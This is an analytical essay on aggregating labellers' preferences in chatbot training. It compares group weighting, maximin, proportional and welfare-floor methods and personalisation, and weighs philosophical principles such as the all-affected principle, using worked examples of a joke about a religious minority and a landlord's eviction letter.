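A cheaper option is to ask an existing language model to answer as a member of the group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 models' ratings of texts with those of real labellers. When given no identity, the models matched White, college-educated labellers best. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black labeller moved their ratings further from those of real Black labellers. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. Black labellers rated texts 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised these models' ratings by 0.080. The models also raised their ratings when told to answer as a woman, although the women in the data rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did.

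*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) got a more favourable result when it instead asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. It compared their answers with the judgements of at least fifty members of the group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements. A few people can differ widely from their group's average, while a model's estimates vary less.

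The two results are compatible. Estimating an average for half the population is easier than imitating the ratings of a smaller group, and Amin and colleagues found larger errors for less common and more narrowly defined groups. People also did better than most of the models at predicting how non-binary people's judgements would differ from men's. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap* that asking models to consider several perspectives helped them predict the combined label but not how the labellers had split.

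Even on the favourable evidence, a prediction worth three to five labels would add little to the ten members' votes in the running example. It would be more useful for a comparison that no member had judged, but the group weight would then magnify any error in the prediction. With equal total weight for the two groups, B wins only if more than two-thirds of members prefer it. The true figure is 80%, so a prediction of 65% would make A win instead. Asking the same model ten times would not make the estimate ten times as informative, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

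If the weight exists because people should have a say in what affects them, there is also a reason to ask members directly, since even a correct guess about their preferences doesn't give them that say. Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions call for the participation of the people concerned, even where a model would estimate their views better. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predictions to find the texts on which to consult a community, and this seems the safest use of them in training too. The developer could use a predicted split between members and non-members to decide where to spend a limited recruitment budget, while still collecting the votes that enter the loss from people.

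### Labellers' privacy

Real members have to say that they belong to the group, which may mean disclosing their religion, sexuality or illnesses. Removing names gives them only weak protection, because the detailed descriptions that helped the 2023 system predict ratings were nearly all unique. Someone who knew a few facts about a labeller might recognise that person.

Fleisig and colleagues looked for less intrusive questions. They found that a labeller's race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographic facts. These answers help with prediction, but a group weight depends on whether the labeller belongs to the group. Social media habits may hint at someone's age, but they are a poor basis for deciding whose vote on a religious joke should count nine times.

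Labellers who keep their membership private would count as non-members. If three of the eight members who chose B kept theirs private, the weighted vote would be tied at 78 each, and if four did, A would win. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that labellers who gave fewer ratings did not get significantly worse predictions, which offers some reassurance to people who would rather share less. But that result is a correlation, and it concerns how many ratings people give, not whether they disclose their group.

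A developer doesn't need to keep a record of who voted for what, because the weighted loss for a comparison depends only on the weighted share. If the weighted vote is 102 to 78, the developer can keep just the 57% and train on that. Storing a weight beside each judgement would be much less private, because a weight of nine next to a comparison about a minority reveals that the labeller belongs to it. But if the developer keeps only the totals, nobody can later try a different weight or check how the group's members voted. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise releasing each labeller's labels and background, which would make such checks possible but put the labellers at greater risk.

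No such compromise is enough for some groups. Fleisig and colleagues warn that when a group faces serious persecution, it may be unsafe for members to identify themselves and label data at all. If no members label data, the group's weight has no votes to multiply.

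## Two alternatives: protect the worst-served group, or keep groups' rankings separate

To use group weights, a developer has to decide whom each response affects. Two other approaches try to avoid that decision. One learns what each group wants and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. The other gives different people different chatbots, so nobody has to combine their rankings.

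### Raising the lowest score

The first approach is called maximin. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took this rule from social choice theory and applied it to language models. Their method fits a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the language model that maximises

the lowest value of R(u) over all groups u,

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. R(u) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the language model's responses, over all prompts. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average and adjusts the language model to raise it.

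Suppose the joke about the minority were the only prompt. Members prefer B by eight to two, so their reward model scores B higher by ln(8/2), or 1.39. Non-members prefer A by sixty to thirty, so theirs scores A higher by 0.69. If each group's two scores are centred on zero, the members' average score is negative when the chatbot gives A more than half the time, and the non-members' is negative when it gives A less than half the time. Under maximin, the chatbot therefore gives each response half the time. The result would be the same if members were 1% of the population or 90%, because the objective doesn't include group sizes.

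The result does depend on where each group's scale has its zero. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes whether one group is better off than another. If each group's less popular response scores zero instead, the chatbot gives A two-thirds of the time under maximin. Maximin therefore requires comparing how well off the groups are, which is no easier than comparing their stakes.

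Chakraborty and colleagues group labellers by their choices, so they don't have to ask about labellers' backgrounds. Their program starts with a few reward models, assigns each labeller to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its assigned labellers, and repeats. This is better for privacy than group weights, but the resulting groups reflect whatever divides labellers most. Since labellers disagree most often about length, the program might find one group that likes short answers and another that likes long ones, with members of the minority in both.

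To test how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate labellers from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%. At ten to one they were 72% and 42%, so the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing would.

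Maximin did better for the second group than a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix. In three tests, GPT-4, judging by that group's tastes, preferred the maximin model's answers to the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time, compared with about 45% for the single reward model. However, the maximin model seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group. Its lead for the second group over a single reward model trained on an even mix was eight, two and three percentage points, on only 50 test prompts.

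In a smaller experiment, four-fifths of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, and maximin produced short, positive ones. Since a review can be both, this experiment doesn't show how well maximin handles a real conflict, such as the one between A and B.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, developed a version of maximin that uses group weights. They train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and try to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This is equivalent to minimising

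the sum over groups g of a(g) × L(g),

where L(g) is the group's average loss and the weights a(g) add up to 1 and take whatever values make the sum largest. After each comparison, the program raises the weight of the labeller's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the weights. Groups that the model keeps predicting badly gain influence.

In the running example, both groups have a loss of 0.69 when A and B are tied, and scoring either one higher raises one group's loss. Maximin therefore produces a tie, as does a group weight of five. Maximin can thus choose the group weight automatically, but it chooses the weight that gives the groups equal losses, regardless of how much each has at stake.

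Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They named the respondents' country in the prompt so the model could learn different answers for each. The method gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start, and results for those countries improved. But for each question, only a country's most popular answer counted as preferred, so minority opinions within a country had no influence.

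A high loss can also mean that a group's own members disagree. If the prompt named the labeller's group in the running example, a perfect model would still have a loss of 0.50 for members and 0.64 for non-members, because non-members are more evenly split. The method would then treat non-members as the worst-served group, although nobody is overruling them. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that maximin may be too cautious and lower average performance, and offer a setting that balances the worst group's results against the average.

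### When the worst-served group is small

The maximin objective ignores a group's size, but size still affects how well a reward model can learn what the group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that maximin did poorly when the worst-served group was a small minority. A reward model that learns only from that group's comparisons has little data, so training against it may raise a score that doesn't reflect the group's preferences.

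Their remedy is to learn a set of features from everyone's comparisons and then give each group its own mix of them. They tested it with simulated groups on two tasks. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. In the second, the majority wanted brief solutions to maths problems and the minority wanted solutions that used guiding questions. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority.

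| Minority's share | Film reviews: maximin | Film reviews: with shared features | Maths: maximin | Maths: with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True preferences known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but plain maximin did better on the maths task once the minority reached 15%. The models were small and the groups artificial, so this threshold may differ elsewhere. Both methods fell well short of what maximin could do with perfect knowledge of each group's preferences.

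Shared features should help when a minority cares about the same qualities as other people but weights them differently. They would help much less with a word that only members recognise as a slur, because non-members' comparisons contain little information about it. The developer still has to recruit members to cover such words, as with group weights.

Even with perfect data, maximin can protect the wrong group. Suppose a prompt asks about the minority's inherited disease, and the least satisfied group is people who want every answer in two sentences. Maximin would favour a shorter explanation, even though patients have far more at stake. A group weight would favour the patients if the developer had correctly identified them as the affected group.

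### Influence in proportion to size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that a chatbot give each response about as often as people rank it first. They score a model by dividing each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first, then taking the lowest of these ratios. A score of 1 means every response gets at least its share.

Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response would achieve this, but comparisons alone don't reveal people's favourites. If half of a population ranks three options X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every comparison between two options is a tie and nobody puts Y first. If the two halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every comparison is still a tie, but half of the people put Y first.

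Comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first. Everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each rival, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest share of the vote against any rival. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green. The method therefore gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the shares of people who rank them first. With X, Y and Z, it gives each option a third of the time, because the two populations produce the same comparisons.

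Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on comparisons can guarantee a ratio above 2/M when there are M options. With a hundred possible responses, no such method can guarantee a response more than 2% of its fair share. The ratio can be much higher in practice. With 1,297 people's rankings of twenty films, the method achieved a ratio of 0.49, while ordinary RLHF scored zero because it concentrated on the most broadly popular films. However, people preferred the method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. When the team trained a language model on simulated preferences, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for level of expertise.

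In the running example, the chatbot would give A 62% of the time and B 38%. This is reasonable for matters of taste, since everyone gets what they want some of the time, but it works less well for harm. If A insults the minority, its members would still see the insult in most answers, and if nobody outside the minority objected to it, members would see it at least nine times in ten. A group weight can give a small group more influence on the few prompts that matter most to it, whereas proportionality gives it the same small share on every prompt.

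### Limits on harm

A developer could instead aim for the highest total welfare but rule out results that harm anyone too much. This requires knowing how strongly each person feels, which pooled comparisons partly hide. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much welfare can be lost as a result. Suppose people who would gain as much as possible from one response and nothing from another choose the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, any training method can end up with only 40% of the best possible average welfare, and ordinary RLHF can do much worse. These are worst cases, and later work may be more favourable to RLHF. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko and colleagues that describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

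Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep each person's preferences separate. They describe every option by a list of features and every person by how much they value each feature. They then summarise a model's behaviour in a single list of numbers, the impact vector:

impact = the average over all choices of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (probability of giving option 1 − ½).

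A person's gain or loss relative to a model that chooses at random is the sum of the numbers in the impact vector, each multiplied by how much the person values the corresponding feature.

For example, suppose that joke A is one unit funnier and one unit more hurtful than B. A model that always gives A has an impact of ½ on each feature. Suppose also that a unit of funniness raises everyone's welfare by 1, while a unit of hurtfulness lowers it by 0.2 for each non-member and 6 for each member. Each non-member is better off by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and each member is worse off by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With ninety non-members and ten members, total welfare rises by 36 − 25 = 11, so a model that maximises it always gives A.

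Now suppose the developer sets a floor, so that no member may be worse off by more than 1. The model can then give A at most 70% of the time, and the total falls to 4.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, that means multiplying each member's welfare by 1.44, the weight at which the two groups' gains and losses balance. The floor can also apply to a group's average instead of to each person. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is set at the highest level everyone can reach together.

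A floor therefore leads to a group weight without anyone choosing the weight directly. But the floor applies to a person's welfare over all prompts, and users ask a chatbot about many things. If jokes like A made up 1% of prompts and a member gained 0.1 on each of the others, her overall gain would be 0.099 − 0.025 = 0.074. Even a floor of zero would then allow the chatbot to tell every such joke. Maximin has the same weakness because it averages over prompts too. A developer could instead calculate the floor only over prompts that affect the group, but would then have to decide which prompts those are.

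Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their methods on four sets of human choices: which patient should get a kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, which chatbot response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. People mostly valued the same things to different degrees in the kidney and food data, but often wanted opposite things in the chatbot and trolley data.

Some of the 2,387 labellers in the chatbot data ended up worse off than under a random model, whether the team maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or let a randomly chosen labeller settle each question. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it more. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of labellers, which made everyone else worse off.

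Some of those labellers may have had unusual but real preferences, while the model may have misjudged others. It estimated fifteen numbers for each person from an average of 57 comparisons. When the team estimated labellers' effects on one another from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.39). A floor for each person could therefore protect an estimation error, and a floor for a whole group would be less likely to do so.

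Letting a random labeller settle each question can in theory do very badly when a few people care a great deal and most care slightly in the other direction. In the tests it lost between 16% (kidneys) and 42% (trolley problems) of the best possible welfare, and the team reports that the extreme pattern did not generally arise. This is some evidence that intense minorities are less common than the argument from stakes suggests. The evidence is weak because the team inferred how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, and because the kidney data record how people choose between patients, not what the patients stood to lose.

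### A separate ranking for each group or user

All these methods produce one model that everyone shares. A developer could instead let the model answer differently depending on who asks. Ramesh and colleagues did this for countries by naming the country in the prompt, and OpenAI has let ChatGPT users write their own standing instructions since 2023.

In the running example, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 62 of the hundred people. If members get B and non-members get A, the number rises only to 68, because thirty non-members and two members disagree with most of their own group. If each person gets the response they prefer, all hundred are satisfied. Most of the benefit here comes from adapting to individuals instead of groups, which also doesn't require the developer to know anyone's religion or ethnicity.

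People's wishes vary enough to make this attractive. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written descriptions of how a chatbot should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought chatbots suppressed.

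People disagreed on some questions. Of those who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. About 12% of all respondents asked for a chatbot that adapts to the user or the situation, and 1% opposed personalisation.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. The answers averaged forty words, so people may have wanted values they didn't mention, and two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately. The question also invited respondents to describe how the chatbot should adapt to different contexts, which may have encouraged requests for customisation. Still, many of the wishes, such as one person's for slang and another's for formal prose, clearly conflict only if everyone has to use the same model.

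Personalisation can also help members of a minority when a rule meant to protect them would fail them. One respondent said they had asked a chatbot to play a transphobic parent so they could practise coming out, and it had refused. Giving the group's preferences more weight might make such refusals more common if most members disliked transphobic text. A chatbot that took account of who was asking, and why, could help this person without writing the same text for everyone.

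### When the people affected are not the users

The main objection to separate rankings is that a response may affect people who never asked for it. If a non-member's chatbot tells joke A, he may post it where members will read it, even though their own chatbots would never have told it. Keeping the rankings separate gives members no say over his chatbot's answers, however much those answers affect them. The problem is clearer still when AI systems take actions that affect more than one person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out they increasingly do. A model that allocates kidneys, for example, can't give every patient the allocation they prefer.

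A defender of personalisation could fairly reply that some jokes hurt nobody when told in private, and that the user is responsible for what he posts. This defence doesn't work for responses that lead directly to harm, such as advice on how to harass a neighbour. The respondents seem to recognise the difference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 21% asked for chatbots to keep people safe, and some of them meant people other than the user.

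A better reply is "personalisation within bounds", a proposal by Kirk and colleagues that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite. Users could adapt a chatbot as they liked, as long as it stayed within rules set by the wider community. Users would choose the length, tone and formatting, which would settle many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues counted. The shared rules would cover responses that could harm others.

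This makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because people will disagree about the shared rules too, and somebody will have to choose how to combine their views. Personalisation is close to an extreme form of weighting by who is affected, since the user gets all the weight when a response matters only to them. A developer who adopts it still has to decide which responses affect other people.

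## Who counts as affected by a response

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant who is two months behind with the rent. Response A demands the money and explains the quickest legal route to eviction. Response B explains the same route but first offers the tenant a repayment plan. The tenant may lose her home, even though the landlord is the only user.

At least five kinds of people could count as affected by a response. The table gives examples for this letter and for the joke about a minority.

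| | Joke about a religious minority | Letter to a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The person who asked for the joke | The landlord |
| People the text describes | The minority | The tenant |
| Later readers | Anyone who sees the joke online | The tenant, and other landlords who copy the letter |
| People on whom someone acts using the text | A colleague whom the user taunts with it | The tenant and her children |
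| Society at large | Everyone who lives with the prejudice it may spread | Neighbours, other renters, taxpayers who pay to rehouse the family |

Some people, such as the tenant, appear in several rows. Others are easy to miss, like her children, who may lose their home because of a letter that never mentions them. A program that looks only for the people a text describes wouldn't find them.

The winning response can depend on which of these people the developer counts as affected. Suppose that of a hundred labellers, ten are landlords, thirty are tenants, and sixty own their homes and have no tenants. Landlords prefer A by 9 to 1, tenants prefer B by 21 to 9, and the other owners prefer A by 36 to 24. The developer uses a group weight of six.

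| Who counts as affected | Labellers with a weight of six | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Landlords | 99 | 51 |
| The person described and acted on | Tenants | 99 | 151 |
| Both of them | Landlords and tenants | 144 | 156 |
| Later readers on a landlords' forum | Landlords | 99 | 51 |
| Society at large | Nobody, since everyone counts as affected | 54 | 46 |

A wins if the developer counts the landlord as the person affected by the letter, and B wins if the developer counts the tenant.

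### The all-affected principle

Angell and Huseby based their case for weighted votes on the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. The idea is at least as old as the Roman legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a book of essays, Fung and Gray (2024) recount that Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but then listed its awkward consequences. People in one city might get a vote on schools but not on zoning. Heavier taxpayers might claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results would matter so much to them.

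In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that the communities an AI system will affect should judge whether it does any good, because adding up everyone's benefits tends to favour majorities. They acknowledge that this raises the question of how to reconcile different viewpoints.

The principle is also incomplete. Angell and Huseby point out that a full version has to say which interests count, and whether a decision must actually affect them or a probable or possible effect is enough.

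### When the vote decides whom it affects

Who counts as affected depends on whether possible effects count or only actual ones. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that people often can't know whom a decision affects until they have made it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the argument with a choice between two options, each of which would affect only one person, a different one in each case. If only actual effects counted, one person would be entitled to a vote if the first option won and the other if it lost, so the result would determine who should have voted.

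The same thing happens if labellers compare a joke about a religious minority with a joke about accountants. It is sensible to count both groups as affected, whichever joke they prefer. But the chatbot could have joked about anyone, just as a government could have spent any sum of money on somebody else. Goodin accepted the implication and wrote that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything, wherever it is decided. He admitted this was impractical and suggested looking for a feasible approximation.

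Goodin's conclusion leaves a developer little room for group weights. If every response possibly affects everyone, every labeller gets the same weight, unless the weights also depend on how likely or how large the effects are. The developer could avoid this by considering only the two responses that labellers are comparing, and weighting any group that either one affects. This seems reasonable for the two jokes, because labellers can't choose a third. It works less well for omissions. If two answers about paying for college both leave out the Pell Grant, nothing in either answer shows that poorer students are worse off. The developer would notice this only by thinking about other answers the chatbot might have given, so Goodin is right that those answers matter.

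Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, but the ideal has none on Goodin's reading. The ideal also doesn't help with second-best choices. If the whole world can't vote on something, it doesn't follow that the largest feasible group should, because the reasons against asking everyone may also apply to that group.

Goodin was not worried about including too many people. He argued that those with nothing at stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out and the affected people would decide. Lagerspetz, who imagines a decision that affects a thousand people but not a million others, replies that real people also vote out of prejudice, trivial interests or mistakes. The hundred labellers' votes on the joke about the minority fit his reply. If the ninety non-members had split evenly, B would have won by 53 to 47, but they preferred A by two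 to one.

Goodin's argument has a problem even if the million do vote at random. A million random votes will typically leave one side ahead by several hundred, so if the affected thousand split 600 to 400, the option most of them prefer wins only about 58% of the time. Lagerspetz notes that people who really had no interest in the result would abstain. This suggests that labelling could easily be improved by offering a "no preference" button and encouraging people to use it.

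### Affected without a claim to a say

A decision may have a large effect on someone without giving them a right to vote on it. In a well-known example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. Suppose she asks a chatbot to help her write a letter turning one of them down. The letter might matter more to him than to her, but it would be absurd to give extra weight to labellers who are rejected suitors when they compare two drafts of it.

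The first part of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) contains several replies. Mark Warren would count only essential interests, meaning interests in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. He adds that having a say never entitles anyone to impose a choice as basic as marriage on someone else. Sean Gray argues that a man whose marriage proposal is refused is disappointed but still in charge of his own life, so he has no democratic complaint.

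In the same collection, Anna Stilz doubts that Warren's restriction helps, since marrying the person you love is surely part of developing your own life. Giving the suitors a smaller vote than the woman doesn't help either, because it is implausible that they should have any vote. She extends the point to organisations. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and faculty. If those applicants had all had a vote, Harvard would probably have had to admit them. A defender could exempt choices that a person or an organisation has a right to make alone. Stilz answers that a theory of rights then decides who gets a vote, and the all-affected principle adds little.

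Her criticism is convincing for the refusal letter, but less so for the landlord's. The landlord may have a legal right to seek an eviction, but that hardly gives him a right to have a chatbot write the harsher of two letters. The developer has to choose a default, and it is not obvious that the landlord should make that choice. A developer might claim, as Stilz does for Harvard, that a private organisation may decide such things without giving outsiders a vote. But that would be a reason to ignore all labellers, and a developer who collects their votes has already decided not to do that.

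Stilz also distinguishes between taking people's interests into account and giving them influence over the decision. The woman should word her refusal kindly, but the suitor doesn't get a vote on the wording. A developer could likewise require every eviction letter to state the tenant's legal rights correctly, without asking any tenants to vote.

Sometimes this protects people better than a vote would. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If thirty million Peruvians and ten million Bolivians voted together, and nearly all the Peruvians wanted to protect jobs in the factories, the Bolivians would lose. She suggests that a commission they could appeal to might treat them more fairly. A defender of group weights could reply that giving each Bolivian a weight of more than three would also protect them, provided they agreed with one another. But the defender would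 then be conceding that simply including affected people may do nothing for them when they are outnumbered.

Lagerspetz thinks that being significantly affected usually gives people a right to be heard, for example through consultation, complaints or appeals. This is weaker than a right to vote. For labelling, it could mean showing all the labellers a short statement from a tenants' group before they compare the letters.

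### Offence at how other people live

Suppose two men ask a chatbot to write their wedding vows. The developer's program detects that the request touches on religion and gives religious labellers a weight of six. Some of them object to the marriage, so they prefer a refusal.

Lagerspetz calls wishes of this kind "nosy" preferences. His example is a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought that his neighbours may be in homosexual relationships. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to take part in a decision, and that a good definition of harm has to leave out nosy preferences and trivial harms. This is hard to do without deciding what is good for people regardless of what they think. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises the more basic problem that arguments from the principle to global democracy don't specify what is wrong with being affected.

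The joke about the minority differs from the wedding vows because it is about the members themselves. If a colleague taunts a member with it, she is clearly harmed. If she is upset to learn that strangers tell such jokes in private, her complaint is closer to a nosy preference, although she could answer that private jokes feed public contempt. Both complaints appear in the data as a vote for B, so a group weight multiplies them equally. A developer could ask members for their reasons, or apply the weight only when a response describes the group or someone is likely to use the response against its members. This condition would rule out extra weight for the wedding vows, which describe only the couple.

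The choice of which interests to count can also determine who holds power. Until the early twentieth century, Swedish and Finnish local elections gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Lagerspetz describes such systems as instruments of class domination but adds that their defenders were at least consistent. They appealed partly to the fact that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. A developer who counted only financial interests would likewise give landlords a strong claim to extra weight.

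### Being subject to a decision

A rival principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Olympe de Gouges appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. One advantage is that we can usually tell in advance who will have to obey a law, without predicting all its consequences.

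Critics think the all-subjected principle picks out the wrong people. Lagerspetz notes that many laws make no practical difference to most of the people who must obey them. Warren, in Fung and Gray, objects that the principle doesn't account for harms that come through markets or across borders. It may not be much narrower than the all-affected principle, because, as Goodin notes in the same volume, states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency abroad. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) suggests that the all-subjected principle might work best as a subset of the all-affected principle.

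On a strict reading, the minority would have no say over a joke, because nobody has to obey it. A chatbot's rules bind its users most directly, since it can refuse their requests. The tenant's position would depend on who uses the chatbot. If a housing authority let it decide who must leave, she would be subject to its decision, but if her landlord only takes its advice, she is subject to him and to the courts. She may lose her home either way, so a developer would find it hard to defend giving her extra weight in only one of these cases.

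Gray proposes looking at power instead of effects. Suppose the United States could pump pollution into Canada whenever it liked but chose not to. Canadians would be unharmed, but they would still depend on American goodwill, and Gray thinks they could fairly complain about that. For chatbots, his approach would favour people the user has power over, such as tenants, employees and patients. A developer could list these relationships in advance without guessing what each landlord will do with a letter. The list would sometimes be wrong, since a widow who lets out one room may have less power than a tenant with a lawyer. It would also leave out most people who tell jokes about a minority, because they have no particular power over its members.

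Gray adds a separate complaint, usurpation, which arises when someone makes decisions in other people's name without involving them, even if the decisions are good. He thinks those people are then entitled to an equal say. An example would be a request to write a public statement on behalf of the religious minority. Even a flattering statement would attribute views to members that they never expressed, so they could claim extra weight without showing that the text harms them.

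### Opposed, overlapping and badly drawn groups

Landlords and tenants both have a great deal at stake in the eviction letter, and their interests mostly conflict. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests learning from the law on fiduciaries, who are people with a legal duty to act for others. One of their duties is impartiality, which can guide how a system combines conflicting interests. But the landlord's lawyer has no duty to be impartial toward the tenant. Whether a chatbot should be impartial depends on whether it is more like that lawyer or a mediator, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

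A developer who chooses to be impartial can do so in more than one way. When each landlord and each tenant had a weight of six, B won by 156 to 144, partly because the pool had three times as many tenants as landlords. If the developer instead counted only these two groups and gave them equal total weight, A would win with 60%, the average of its 90% support among landlords and its 30% support among tenants.

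The better method depends on whom the labellers represent. If they represent all landlords and tenants, the size of each group should matter. If they represent the people this particular letter affects, the groups are one landlord and one household. If everyone involved has the same amount at stake and tenants' votes represent the whole household, A wins with 60% when the tenant lives alone, the vote is tied when she has one child, and B wins with 55% when she has two. The result therefore depends on how many children she has, but the landlord's prompt probably wouldn't mention them.

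People who belong to more than one group raise a simpler problem. A joke about the minority's women affects people who are both women and members of the minority. A program that multiplied the two group weights would count each of them 36 times. Angell and Huseby's criterion avoids this because a person's weight depends on her interests, not on how many groups she belongs to. If both memberships reflect the same interest in not being the joke's target, that interest should count once. The developer could treat the minority's women as the affected group and give them a single weight, although a pool of a hundred labellers might include only five of them.

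Someone who rents her own home and lets out another has interests on both sides of the eviction letter. If she votes honestly for what suits her overall, her vote already shows which interest matters more to her. Her vote shouldn't get more weight because she belongs to both groups, and it may deserve less if her two interests nearly cancel out.

Defining the affected group too broadly can undo the effect of the weighting. B won the vote on the joke by 78 to 72 when each of the ten members of the religious minority had a weight of six. If the developer instead gave that weight to all religious labellers, and thirty labellers from other religions preferred A by 20 to 10, the same ratio as the other non-members, A would win by 172 to 128. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) compares this kind of problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral districts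 to help their own party, changing the result without changing the voters or their preferences.

A definition can also be too narrow. The joke may hurt former members of the religion too, and people whom strangers mistake for members. A developer could include these people by asking labellers whether others have treated them as members, as well as what they believe.

### Affected people who cannot take part

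Nobody can hire the tenant's children as labellers, and Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. He thinks excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents count, because parents care about their children's success. That is plausible for the eviction letter, since the tenant and her children all need the home. It is much less plausible when a gay teenager asks how to come out to his parents, because he may be afraid of them. Baum also observes that young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people than their elders are.

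Adults who remember being in a similar position might represent the teenager better than parents would. But the developer would have to decide which adults understand him, so its opinion would affect the result before anyone voted. Baum warns that using proxies also raises the questions of who should speak for absent people and how anyone can find out what those people want.

Future people can't take part either. Baum worries that an AI system that learns only from people alive today will neglect the far larger number who may live later. Lagerspetz denies that the all-affected principle covers future people, because they can't act politically in the present. Appointing someone to speak for them might improve decisions, but he doesn't count this as participation, since they can't choose their representative. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle ...*, goes further, arguing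 that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. If so, leaving them out doesn't breach the principle. Few responses have predictable effects that far ahead, though advice to a government on storing nuclear waste might.

The most troubling gap among labellers is the absence of people who would be in danger if they identified themselves. Members of a persecuted religion may be able to label only from abroad, and exiles may differ from those who stayed in age, education or politics. Giving the group's labels a heavy weight would magnify the effect of those differences. It may be safer to use Stilz's distinction and protect the group's interests with a fixed rule, such as a ban on helping anyone identify its members. Exiles could advise on the rule without anyone treating their labels as representative of the whole group.

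### What a rule could settle

Baum offers a useful way to sort these problems. He argues that anyone who builds an AI system to follow society's views has to make three kinds of decision:

- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how to find out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how to combine them.

He illustrates the first two with self-driving cars. A car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast, although everyone else would benefit if it saved energy. In one study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. Measurement matters because some environmentalists drive fast themselves, so a car that copied their driving would speed, while one that asked for their opinion would not.

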